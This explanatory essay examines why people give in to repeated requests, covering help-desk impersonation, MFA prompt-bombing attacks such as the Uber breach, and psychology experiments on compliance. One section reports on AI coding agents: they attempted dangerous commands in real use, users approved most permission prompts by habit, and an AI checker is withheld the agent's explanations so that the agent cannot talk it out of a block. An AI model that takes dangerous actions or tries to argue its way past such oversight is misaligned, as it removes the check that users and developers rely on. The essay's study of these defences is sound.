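A call-back works only if the number on file still reaches the employee. Many people ring a help desk because they have lost or replaced a phone, and the agent then needs another way to verify them. A call-back could also reach an impostor. Clorox alleges that the desk changed the phone number on one account at the intruder's request, and the carriers in the Princeton study moved 39 numbers to the researchers' SIM cards. A company should therefore require stronger proof for changing a phone number than for resetting a password, such as an appearance in person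 or confirmation from a manager whom the agent rings on a listed number.

Another option is to take the decision away from the agent. Darren James of Specops Software, which sells password tools, told CPO Magazine that help-desk providers should offer self-service resets and make verification mandatory for every other request. Clorox had moved toward this with MyID, but agents could evidently still reset a password without it. Agents would lose that discretion only if the reset system blocked resets until the employee had passed the check.

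Such a system would also protect the agent. Pleading works only when the person hearing it can do what the caller wants, and an agent who can't override the system has less reason to feel guilty and is harder to blame for a long call. But some genuine employees will fail any automated check, so somebody must be able to help them, and an attacker will try to reach that person. A company can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each exception, so that persuading one isn't enough.

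The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. A system that enforced every check should have stopped the Princeton calls in which clerks forgot a check, unless clerks could tick a box without doing it. It would not have stopped callers who passed a weak check, so companies need to improve the checks as well as enforce them.

Training alone is less reliable. In the office-key experiment by Bullee and colleagues, more than a third of the warned employees still handed over their keys. If Clorox is right about the internal notes, Cognizant's agents were trained on the new process six months before they ignored it.

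No published trial seems to have measured how much call-backs or enforced checks reduce impersonation at help desks. A company could easily run one by randomly assigning its help-desk teams to the old or the new procedure and having testers pose as employees. If 20% of testers got through under the old procedure and 5% under the new one, about 75 calls to each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if agents on the same team tend to behave alike.

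Companies can also limit the damage when an impostor gets through. Rom Carmel, whose company Apono sells access controls, told Security Boulevard that employees should have privileged access only for the short periods when they need it. Co-op's experience gives some support to containment more generally. Co-op had divided its systems into separate zones, its online shop and payments kept running, and its monitoring detected the intruders within minutes of the first misuse. That misuse came about an hour after the reset, so an automatic alert to the real employee's phone might have exposed the impostor sooner.

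## Flooding people with approval requests

Many companies ask employees to use their phones to confirm each login. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the usual steps. The user enters a username and password, the login system sends a notification to an app, and the user presses "approve". Users are supposed to approve only their own logins, and this rule matters most when somebody else has the password.

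An attacker who has an employee's password can trigger a new approval prompt with every login attempt, and hundreds in a short time. Few real attacks come closer to plain repetition, because the prompts are all alike and the attacker gives no reason for them. The attacker can try again immediately after each refusal, so an employee who has correctly denied forty prompts can still let the attacker in by mistakenly approving one.

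According to CISA, people approve these prompts by accident, to make them stop, or because they assume one of them is genuine. Only people who approve a prompt to make the rest stop have clearly been worn down. Someone who mistakes a prompt for their own login could do so the first time, so a flood works on them mainly by giving them more chances to make that mistake.

### Lapsus$ and the Uber contractor

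Lapsus$ was a loosely organised extortion group, with some teenage members, that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in late 2021 and 2022. The fullest official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a US panel of government officials and security experts. The attackers kept sending employees approval prompts, sometimes late at night, until they accepted one. In a few cases they also posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the prompts.

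The Board reports that the attackers used flooding, but it gives no counts to show how often this worked. Some attackers also paid employees to approve prompts, so an approved prompt in a company's records can reflect a bribe rather than exhaustion or a mistake.

Kroll's *MFA Prompt Bombing No More* (2022) includes a post from the Lapsus$ Telegram channel in which a member of the group argued for wearing people down with repeated requests. Some login systems phone the user instead of sending a notification, and the member wrote that an employee who gets 100 calls at 1 am while trying to sleep "will more than likely accept it". The member presumably had experience of such attacks, but was also boasting to a large audience.

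Kroll, which investigates breaches for companies, often heard two explanations from people who had approved such prompts. Some had been worn down and just wanted their phone to stop buzzing. Others wanted to keep their computer working and apparently thought approving was the right thing to do. Kroll also says people are far more likely to accept a fraudulent prompt on Friday evenings, but gives no figures.

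The best-known case is the breach at Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts and internal tools, and posted a message to the whole company on Slack.

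Uber doesn't mention any message to the contractor, but according to WIRED, the attacker claimed to have sent prompts for more than an hour before contacting the contractor on WhatsApp. There the attacker posed as an Uber IT worker and said that the prompts would stop once the contractor approved the login. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* gives a slightly different version, in which the contractor gave in "after an hour of pestering", which could include the WhatsApp messages.

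If WIRED's version is right, the prompts alone failed for over an hour, and the contractor gave in only after the attacker used a false identity and a false explanation. But the WhatsApp message depended on the flood of prompts, because it offered to end a nuisance the attacker had created. Without the prompts, the contractor might well have ignored a message from a stranger. Attackers who flood an employee's inbox with spam and then call pretending to be the help desk rely on the same combination.

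The claim about the message comes from the attacker, who had reason to make the break-in sound clever. Uber's account doesn't mention the message, but the company published it within days, while still investigating, so the omission doesn't refute the claim. The case is good evidence that flooding can contribute to a breach, but weak evidence that flooding alone is enough to cause one.

### What the numbers count

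Microsoft saw about 6,000 flooding attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). How often people approve the requests is harder to establish because the published percentages use very different denominators.

Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, reports in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* gives an acceptance rate of 5%, using data on 15,000 attacks recorded by Duo, Cisco's login-approval service. It also says that accepted prompts were the underlying cause of 25% of the security incidents that Cisco's response team handled in early 2024. That figure is a share of incidents, so it doesn't show how easily people give in.

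Verizon's figure for 2025 is also a share of incidents. DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributed to that year's report, gives it as 14% of social engineering incidents, compared with 57% for phishing and 30% for pretexting. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) ties the incidents to a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns that spammed many targets around the world, and attributes the technique's appearance in the data mainly to better reporting by Verizon's partners. With 3,208 incidents in that part of the analysis, 14% is about 450. A few campaigns can easily produce that many, so the share could fall sharply in a year without them.

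| Figure | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | Users who receive a first simple approval request | Weinert |
| 5% | Prompt attacks in Duo's data, June 2023 to May 2024 | Cisco Talos |
| 25% | Incidents handled by Cisco's response team, early 2024 | Cisco Talos |
| 14% | Social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 report | DomainTools |

### Attrition, accident or many small chances

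If each prompt has a constant 1% chance of approval, an attacker who sends five prompts will succeed about 4.9% of the time, close to the 5% in Cisco's data. The match may be a coincidence, since the two companies studied different users and Cisco doesn't give the average number of prompts per attack. But the calculation shows that a 5% success rate could occur without anyone being worn down.

Most people who accepted a fraudulent prompt had received between one and five, and a very small number had received 20 to 50. This looks like strong evidence against attrition, but it depends on how long attackers kept going. Suppose that attackers target 1,000 people, stop after five prompts with 980 of them, and send the other 20 up to 50 prompts. With a constant 1% chance, about 49 people approve one of the first five prompts and about 7 approve a later one. If the chance triples to 3% after the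 fifth prompt, the later approvals rise only to about 14. Most approvals come early in both cases, although the second involves substantial attrition. (These numbers are invented.)

In Cisco's data, requests most often failed because the user didn't respond within 60 seconds, after which the request expired. Many of the "refusals" were therefore probably not decisions. An employee who approves the fifth prompt may have had the phone in a bag during the first four, in which case repetition helped the attacker by getting the prompt noticed.

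The timing of the attacks also suggests that people approve requests by mistake. In the United States the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 am Eastern time, when many people are logging in for the day and expect a prompt. Cisco Talos concludes that attackers send a few requests and move on to the next person if nobody answers. The timing data cover attempts rather than successes, but this strategy makes sense only if attackers expect people to mistake the prompt for one from their own login. An attacker trying to wear someone down would do better at 1 am, as the Lapsus$ member recommended.

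A small chance of a mistaken approval, repeated over many people, probably explains most of the successes in Cisco's data. Attrition remains plausible for the rare long floods, and some people told Kroll they wanted the buzzing to stop, which is direct evidence that it happens. To measure attrition, a company that runs a login system would need to calculate how likely people are to give in at each successive prompt.

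A limit of ten prompts an hour would end the long floods but do little about approvals within the first five prompts. A better response is to treat a refused prompt as a warning that someone else has the password. CISA advises companies to investigate refusals, and Weinert recommends automatically changing the passwords of users at risk so the attacker can't send more prompts.

### Typing a number instead of tapping yes

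Number matching removes the one-tap approval. The login screen shows a number (two digits in Microsoft's version) that the user must type into the app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see that screen, and each attempt produces a new number, so even an exhausted employee who wants to give in can only guess.

Number matching stops plain repetition but not pretexting, because the attacker can still see the number and send it to the employee with a story about why it's needed. In the attacker's account of the Uber breach, the fake IT worker was already in touch with the contractor on WhatsApp and could have sent a number there. But having to enter a number, rather than just tap a button, might have made the contractor suspicious.

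Weinert writes that number matching "eliminated" these attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments. The claim is plausible but hard to assess, because he doesn't give the number of users or attacks, and Microsoft was promoting its own product. The studies also combined number matching with showing users the location of the login attempt and the app involved, so it is unclear how much each change contributed, although it is easier to see how number matching would stop the attacks.

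Almost 10,000 organisations were using Microsoft's number matching by September 2022, and Microsoft planned to begin enforcing it in May 2023, according to SC Media. Flooding didn't disappear. The 15,000 attacks Cisco reported all came later, though they targeted users of a different company's service. CISA considers number matching one of the best interim measures but prefers methods that resist phishing altogether. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends passwordless logins built on the FIDO2 standard, which ties a login to the genuine website and gives the user no code to pass on.

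### The same prompts without an attacker

People also approve requests too readily when nobody is trying to wear them down. AI coding agents are programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission as they work. Users of Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of these requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, gives a figure of 97%.

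An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. If only 3% of requests deserved a refusal, a user who checked every request carefully would still approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they can say no. But a developer may reject a plan because another approach would be better, which is a different judgement from deciding whether a command is dangerous.

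In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, an outside research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

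The decline fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to something the more often they see it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, review earlier research showing that repeated exposure to browser warnings and security dialogs can reduce people's attention to them. They also cite research showing that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them.

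A long run of correct approvals makes it easy for a habituated developer to approve a bad request, and the developer may never notice that this one is different. In attrition, by contrast, an employee who has been refusing a request knows it is suspicious but is worn down and gives in anyway.

However, repetition within the session explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, compared with 95% later. Some may already have been in the habit of approving requests at work, and others may not have recognised the danger. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful.

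Anthropic doesn't describe assigning the number of earlier prompts at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. That could also explain part of the 12-point difference. The company also published the study to support a change to its own product. Still, the older research on warnings gives reason to expect an effect in this direction.

Independent evidence comes from *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they checked an agent's code and actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. General carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation. The difference may be because code review is an established routine, whereas a permission request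 interrupts the work.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents skipped close review more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger evidently isn't enough to keep people attentive. But the most frequent users may both hear about more incidents and see more prompts, which could explain the difference. The sample also wasn't representative.

Some people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic likewise found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Repeated requests can therefore defeat a safeguard even if the user would have judged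 each one correctly, because the user eventually turns the requests off.

Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help users much if it leaves out what they need to know.

### What developers changed

Number matching would help little here. It proves that a user started a login, but a developer using an agent has already started it and would just copy the number. People who build agents have instead tried to make them ask less often or ask about something more meaningful.

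*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several of these designs. A rule that always allows a type of command reduces fatigue but quietly widens what the agent may do. A sandbox, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, limits the damage if it is configured correctly. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject plans at a high rate, which suggests that they read them, but a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

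Letting users write the rules in advance may work less well than having each action reviewed. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules written by the participants blocked fewer actions that went too far than asking participants to approve each action or having an AI model review them. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

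Anthropic chose automated review. It released a preview of auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Routine actions go ahead, while an AI model checks riskier ones and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the experiment with paid testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

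The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it out of its decision. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the next.

Claude Code also limits repeated attempts by going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This sends the most doubtful cases to a human, and the human reviewers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. A user who rarely sees a prompt may examine it more closely, but the experiment didn't test that because its reviewers saw prompts throughout.

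## Experiments on asking, asking again and guilt

Refusing a person is harder than denying a login prompt, because it means disappointing someone face to face. Social psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1960s. Unlike breach records, their experiments include refusals as well as successes.

### How often people simply say yes

In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019), an experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter said only that the phone had to leave the room for a moment "to check for some things". One hundred students complied, 56 of them without hesitating. Another 100 students only imagined the request. About 28% of them said they would agree, and 14% said a reasonable person would.

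This was close to plain asking. The experimenter was an undergraduate in ordinary clothes who made no threats and moved on as soon as anyone refused. But the experimenter was also running the study the students had come to take part in, which lent the request some authority. Only students who asked about the purpose were given a pretext, that the experimenter was checking for illegal apps, and fewer than ten asked.

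The result held up in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), where 92% of people agreed to a search, while 27% of those who imagined being asked said they would. The gap remained when the experimenter asked to search bags instead of phones, when the sample was more representative, and when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

Most drivers also agree when police ask to search their cars. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles officers asked 16,228 drivers for permission, and all but three agreed, though this may partly reflect how officers filled in their forms. In Illinois, between 85% and 88% of drivers consented from 2015 to 2018, according to EFF, a digital rights group. A roadside request from an armed officer carries pressure of its own, so these rates don't show the effect of asking alone.

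Doctors are a closer match for help-desk agents, because their job includes withholding things that people ask for. Patients who request a particular medicine are much more likely to get it, according to *Self-reported responsiveness to direct-to-consumer drug advertising and medication use*, but they may also be the patients who need it most. Richard Kravitz and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, a randomised trial in which actors posing as patients made 298 visits to 152 American doctors. Some actors described major depression, and others described an adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress for which, according to *Serotonin and Depression*, doctors don't usually prescribe antidepressants. The table gives the share of visits that ended with an antidepressant prescription.

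| Symptoms | No request | General request for medicine | Request for Paxil by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

Actors portraying patients with adjustment disorder were more than five times as likely to get a prescription if they asked for Paxil, a brand of antidepressant. They didn't need to plead or ask repeatedly.

Antidepressants are a standard treatment for major depression, so in visits for that condition the request often prompted good care rather than making the doctor give way. Even with milder symptoms, the doctor learns from a request that the patient is willing to take pills and may reasonably take that into account, whereas a clerk who has to verify every caller has no such discretion.

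The trial also covers only open requests. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review, concludes that patients more often influence clinicians in subtler ways, such as by how they describe their problems.

### Asking again after a refusal

In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) had 19 Stanford students ask strangers on campus for two favours in a row. The students asked each stranger to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter. A third of the strangers agreed to fill in the questionnaire. The students expected 18% of those who refused the questionnaire to agree to post the letter, but 43% did.

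The success rate rose from 33% on the first request to 43% on the second, even though the most willing people had presumably said yes already. Asking again may have worn people down, but the letter may also have been the easier favour. Another sample had rated the two favours as about equally large, but the students asked people who were already walking towards the post office, which was at most 50 yards out of their way. No group of strangers heard only the second request, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

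An older experiment points the other way. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked 24 people to take a group of young people at risk of turning to crime to a museum for two hours, and then asked them to take the same group to the zoo for two hours. Sixteen refused the museum trip, and only one of those agreed to the zoo. A third of people who were asked only about the zoo agreed. Some of the drop is because anyone unwilling to spend an afternoon with the group would turn down both trips. The true rate of agreement after a refusal could also be as high as 30%, since only 16 people refused the first request.

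The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski reported a larger test in 2011. An experimenter asked 400 students in dormitories to do one of two favours for a blind student, completing a long survey or recording five pages of a textbook, and then asked for the other either immediately or two or three days later. Just under half agreed to whichever favour came first. Of the students who refused it, 58% agreed to the second favour when asked immediately, and 39% agreed when asked two or three days later.

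The comparison between the two delays is the most useful part. Everyone in both groups had just refused, so differences between people who refuse and people who don't can't explain a gap between the groups. With about a hundred refusers in each group, chance is also unlikely to explain it. Having just said no apparently makes people more willing to agree to something else, and the effect fades within days.

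Franklin Boster and colleagues tested a more persistent approach in 2009. They asked passers-by to watch a bicycle for about ten minutes, and when someone refused, they asked why not and argued against the reason. Agreement rose from 40% after the first request to 60% after the arguments, so roughly a third of those who first refused eventually agreed. The samples were very small, and a second experiment gave no clear evidence that arguing worked better than simply asking.

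| Experiment | What refusers heard next | Refusers who agreed | Agreement with a first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues | Nearly the same favour, at once | 6% | 33% |
| Newark and colleagues | A different favour, at once | 43% | 33% |
| Dolinski | A different favour, at once | 58% | 49% |
| Dolinski | A different favour, days later | 39% | 49% |
| Boster and colleagues | Arguments for the same favour | about 33% | 40% |

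The case nearest to plain repetition did worst by a wide margin. Newark and colleagues suggest this is because someone who keeps asking for virtually the same thing can seem rude, and it's easier to refuse a rude person. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. For example, spending a Saturday with a group of teenagers is a much bigger favour than posting a letter. Still, none of the experiments supports the idea that a bare second request works better than the first. Nearly all stop at two requests, so they can't show what a tenth would do.

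### Asking for too much first

Cialdini and colleagues were mainly interested in a technique they called door-in-the-face, in which the requester asks for something huge, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's website, gives their example. The huge request was to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre two days a week for two years, and the smaller one was the trip to the zoo.

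Almost everybody refuses the huge request, so the people who hear the smaller one are an ordinary mix of those who give in easily and those who don't. This makes the technique much easier to study than plain repetition. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment with 410 people in Cologne and got much the same result as in 1975. Starting with the huge request worked better than making the small request alone. It also worked better than making two similar small requests, so hearing a second request can't explain the effect. Genschow and colleagues favour Cialdini's explanation, that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return.

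Following a refused request with a smaller one has a small effect on average. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the early experiments and found a correlation of 0.15 under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, that means roughly 57% agree with the technique and 43% without it. It worked only for good causes and when the smaller request came soon after the refusal. According to the University at Buffalo (2012), a later meta-analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe found that the technique is much better at getting people to say yes than at getting them to do what they agreed to. The correlation was 0.126 for saying yes, but smaller and not statistically significant for actual behaviour.

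That last result matters less for safeguards than it might seem, because an agent who agrees to reset a password does it on the spot, without the week that someone who promises to volunteer has to think of an excuse.

The restriction to good causes matters more. In 2002, Magdalena Paska asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition for abolishing parking spaces reserved for disabled people. When that was her only request, 37.5% signed, but only 12.5% did after she first asked them to help collect signatures, which everybody refused. She got a similar result when she asked students to sign a petition against public support for the homeless. Perhaps the larger request gave people time to notice what they were being drawn into. An attacker who opens with an outrageous request may alert the agent in the same way.

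The technique also seems to depend on the same person making both requests, which suggests that any obligation people feel after refusing doesn't extend to a stranger. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), 22% of people who had first heard a large request agreed to a moderate one from a different organisation, compared with 33% of people who had heard no earlier request.

### Milgram's prods as repeated requests

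Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 are the best-known example of repeated requests in psychology. Each participant was told to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The shocks were fake, but the learner, an actor, grunted, protested and screamed. Nearly everybody holds the rule at stake, which is not to go on hurting someone who begs you to stop.

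When a participant resisted, the experimenter had four scripted replies, or prods, to use in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and "You have no other choice, you must go on". More than half of the participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment decades later, stopping everyone soon after the learner's first cries at 150 volts. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that 70% of his participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. In Burger's study, 64% continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth, according to Haslam, Reicher and Birney in *Nothing by mere authority*.

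These percentages are the chance of yielding at the next request, and they fall steeply. If hesitant participants heard the four prods in order until they gave in, about 81% would continue after the first or second, and the last two would add only about two percentage points.

This is only weak evidence against attrition, since sorting alone could make the percentages fall. The wording also changed, from a polite request to an order. Because the order always came last, Burger's figures can't separate the effect of wording from that of sorting.

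Haslam and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the four prods in an online experiment. They asked 100 volunteers to describe each of 30 pictured groups of people by choosing a word from a list of insults. The first picture was of the Ku Klux Klan and the last was of a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more unpleasant. Each volunteer saw only one of the prods, repeated after every picture, and could then continue or stop.

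Volunteers who read that the experiment required them to continue went further than those who read "Please continue" or those who read that they had no choice. "Please continue" had worked best in Burger's laboratory, so its success there was probably due in part to coming first, when participants were only beginning to object. Telling people they had no choice worked badly even when it didn't come last, which suggests that the wording itself puts people off.

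Haslam and colleagues conclude that people continue because they believe in the science, not because someone orders them to. Four sentences tested on 25 people each are limited evidence for that, particularly when no one was screaming and a volunteer could leave with a click. The researchers also didn't test persistence after a refusal. Each volunteer saw the same sentence up to 30 times, but always after doing what the researchers wanted.

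David Kaposi studied recordings of 140 of Milgram's sessions for The Open University's *‘Please continue’*. "Please continue" was by far the most common prod and almost always worked. When the experimenter argued with a participant, the participant usually quit. This doesn't prove that arguing is a mistake, because the experimenter presumably argued most with people who were already about to leave.

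*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later study of 136 recordings by Kaposi and David Sumeghy. They found that even fully obedient participants broke the rules of the supposed memory test in about 48% of their shock sequences. Many read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. Participants who eventually quit had broken the rules less often, in about 31% of the sequences they completed. This is some evidence against the idea that devotion to science kept people going. The recordings don't show people's motives, though, and a frightened participant who believed in the experiment might also have rushed.

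A cleaner test of persistence would give everyone who refuses the same polite prod four times. If the chance of continuing still fell from 64% to zero, the wording of the order could not explain the drop.

### Guilt already felt and guilt laid on

Findings on guilt differ depending on whether people already feel guilty about something when a request arrives or the requester tries to make them feel guilty about refusing.

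Guilt that people already feel makes them more helpful. In 1969, Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross had participants press a switch that either sounded a buzzer or, they believed, shocked another person. That person later asked for help with phone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees. About three quarters of those who thought they had given shocks agreed, compared with about a quarter of the others.

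Guilt can also lead people to help someone they haven't harmed. Regan, Williams and Sparling (1972) had a man ask women in a shopping centre to take his picture with a camera that wouldn't work. He told some of the women that they had broken it and told the others not to worry. Shortly afterwards, another person walked past with groceries falling out of a torn bag. Of the women he had blamed, 55% pointed this out, compared with 15% of the others.

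Daniel O'Keefe pooled experiments of this kind in *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000) and found an average correlation of a little under 0.3 between having done something wrong and complying with a later request. That is nearly twice the figure for door-in-the-face. If half of all people complied overall, a correlation of this size would mean that roughly 64% of those who had done something wrong complied, compared with 36% of everyone else.

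O'Keefe also found that more explicit guilt appeals made people feel guiltier but persuaded them less. People who notice an attempt to make them feel guilty may resent it, which makes refusing easier. Coulter and Pinto (1995) found signs of this when they showed working mothers advertisements with guilt appeals of different strengths. The strongest appeals made the women angry.

*When Guilt Works* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) found that guilt appeals do have a small positive effect on average. O'Keefe's finding is about making the appeal more forceful, and a mild appeal may well do better than none.

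Most pleading callers are in the weaker position because they have to create the guilt during the call, and an agent who has followed the rules has done nothing wrong. A caller who claims that the company has already harmed them, and is believed, is closer to the redwood experiment, but an impostor would have to invent the harm, and checking the story would show that it was false.

Guilt might also explain why door-in-the-face works, if people feel bad about refusing the first request and agree to the second to make up for it. The evidence is mixed. Guilty people in the shopping centre helped a stranger, but people who had refused one organisation became less helpful to another. The University of Texas at Austin's *Popular door in the face persuasion strategy can sometimes backfire* (2013) reports that, after refusing an extreme request, people who tended to think abstractly rated themselves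 as more selfish than concrete thinkers did. People who have just concluded that they are selfish may find it easier to refuse again, because refusing fits their view of themselves.

### Why saying no is hard

Sommers and Bohns argue that people hand over their phones because refusing face to face is awkward and can imply that the person asking isn't trustworthy. People who only imagine the request don't feel this pressure, so they expect to refuse. Overlooking the same pressure would explain why the Stanford students were so pessimistic about asking again.

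Students' own ratings support this directly. On a seven-point scale, those who had been asked for their phones rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on average, while those imagining the request rated it at 4.1. But that difference is less than one point, while predicted and actual compliance differed by 69 percentage points. Either a little extra pressure greatly increases compliance, or something else also contributes to the gap.

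Trust is one possible explanation. A student may reasonably assume that a university wouldn't let an experimenter copy private photos, so handing over the phone would be fairly safe. People who only imagine the request may picture a more sinister stranger. Habit is another possible explanation, since participants who faced the request in the later experiments reported acting more mindlessly than the forecasters expected. Agreeing mindlessly has nothing to do with embarrassment and resembles the developers' habit of approving every command.

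Not knowing that they can refuse explains less of why people comply. In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told some students that they had the right to refuse and would still be paid. Most of them believed it, but 83% of the group still handed over their phones, compared with 90% of those who were not told this.

The social-cost explanation could support attrition if each refusal made the next one more uncomfortable. In two further studies, Newark and colleagues had people rate how bad they would feel about refusing a second favour, and the results conflict. In one study, people who had refused the first favour expected less discomfort than people who had granted it (4.2 against 4.9 out of 7). In the other, which involved bigger favours, those who had refused expected more (4.8 against 3.9). Both studies also relied on people imagining a refusal, which they evidently do poorly.

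Some of the other explanations make different predictions about plain repetition. If people yield because they owe the requester a concession, repeating the same request should fail, as it did with the zoo trip. It should succeed if they yield because asking again shows real need. The results so far fit the first prediction better.

### From favours to guarded rules

Most of these participants gave up something of their own, such as ten minutes of their time or access to their phone. A help-desk agent gives away something that belongs to the employer, and can cite a rule when refusing. That should make refusing easier. But helping callers is the agent's job, and agreeing has no immediate downside for the agent.

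People sometimes agree to requests that are slightly wrong. *Why “Yes” Is More Powerful Than “No”*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by Bohns in which strangers were as likely to deface a library book for nothing as for a dollar. More than a third of Paska's drivers signed a petition against disabled parking. But neither group was responsible for protecting the books or the parking spaces.

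The antidepressant trial is better evidence about trained staff, because the doctors were at work and a prescription had consequences. It supports the view that professionals respond strongly to a single request. The office-key experiment by Bullee and colleagues also supports this view, since most of the unwarned employees gave a stranger their keys without repeated pressure.

The experiments on second requests apply less well to agents. All of the favours were small or charitable, the people who refused had no rule to uphold, and the people asking gave up early. An agent who has already refused for a stated reason, on a recorded line, has more to lose by changing their answer than a passer-by does. The 43% and 58% figures are therefore not reliable estimates of how many agents would yield to a second call.

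The finding that people underestimate how often others comply probably does transfer. A manager who assumes that staff would never reset a password for a stranger is making the same kind of prediction as the students who said that a reasonable person would refuse to hand over the phone, so test calls are a better guide to what staff would do.

### What makes refusing easier

Telling people they may refuse has had disappointing results, though the phone experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. Only about 50 students heard each version of the request, so the drop in agreement from 90% to 83% is compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of 20 points. Outside the laboratory, Illya Lichtenberg found no decline in consent to car searches after Ohio began requiring police to tell drivers they were free to leave. Many drivers told him they expected to be searched whatever they answered,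 and some who refused were searched anyway.

In the office-key experiment, by contrast, the warning about social engineering reduced compliance considerably. The requests and settings were different, but the warning also gave people a reason to refuse, while a notice of their rights only gives them permission.

*Giving People the Words to Say No Leads Them to Feel Freer to Say Yes* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024) compared telling people that they could refuse with giving them specific words for refusing. The words made people feel freer, but as the title suggests, that doesn't mean they refused more often. Someone who has an easy way to refuse and still agrees has agreed more willingly, which matters a great deal for consent to a police search but doesn't keep an impostor out.

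A set sentence may also spare a guard from having to invent an excuse or accuse anyone of lying. For example, an agent can read out "I can't reset this until I've called you back on your listed number." This gives the caller no personal reason to argue with, whereas Boster's researchers asked "why not?" to get such a reason.

In Dolinski's research, people who had refused a favour were much less likely to agree to another after two or three days than straight away, and refusing one organisation did not make them more likely to agree to a request from a different one. This suggests that an agent who has just refused should end the call or hand it to a colleague who knows about the refusal, instead of staying on the line to discuss other options.

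## Police questioning and the rule against asking again

Unlike a help-desk agent, who can hang up after refusing a caller, a suspect under arrest cannot leave, and the officer who wants an answer decides when the questioning stops. Repeated asking could be unusually harmful in this setting, so psychologists have tried to measure its effect and courts have tried to limit it.

### A test that asks everything twice

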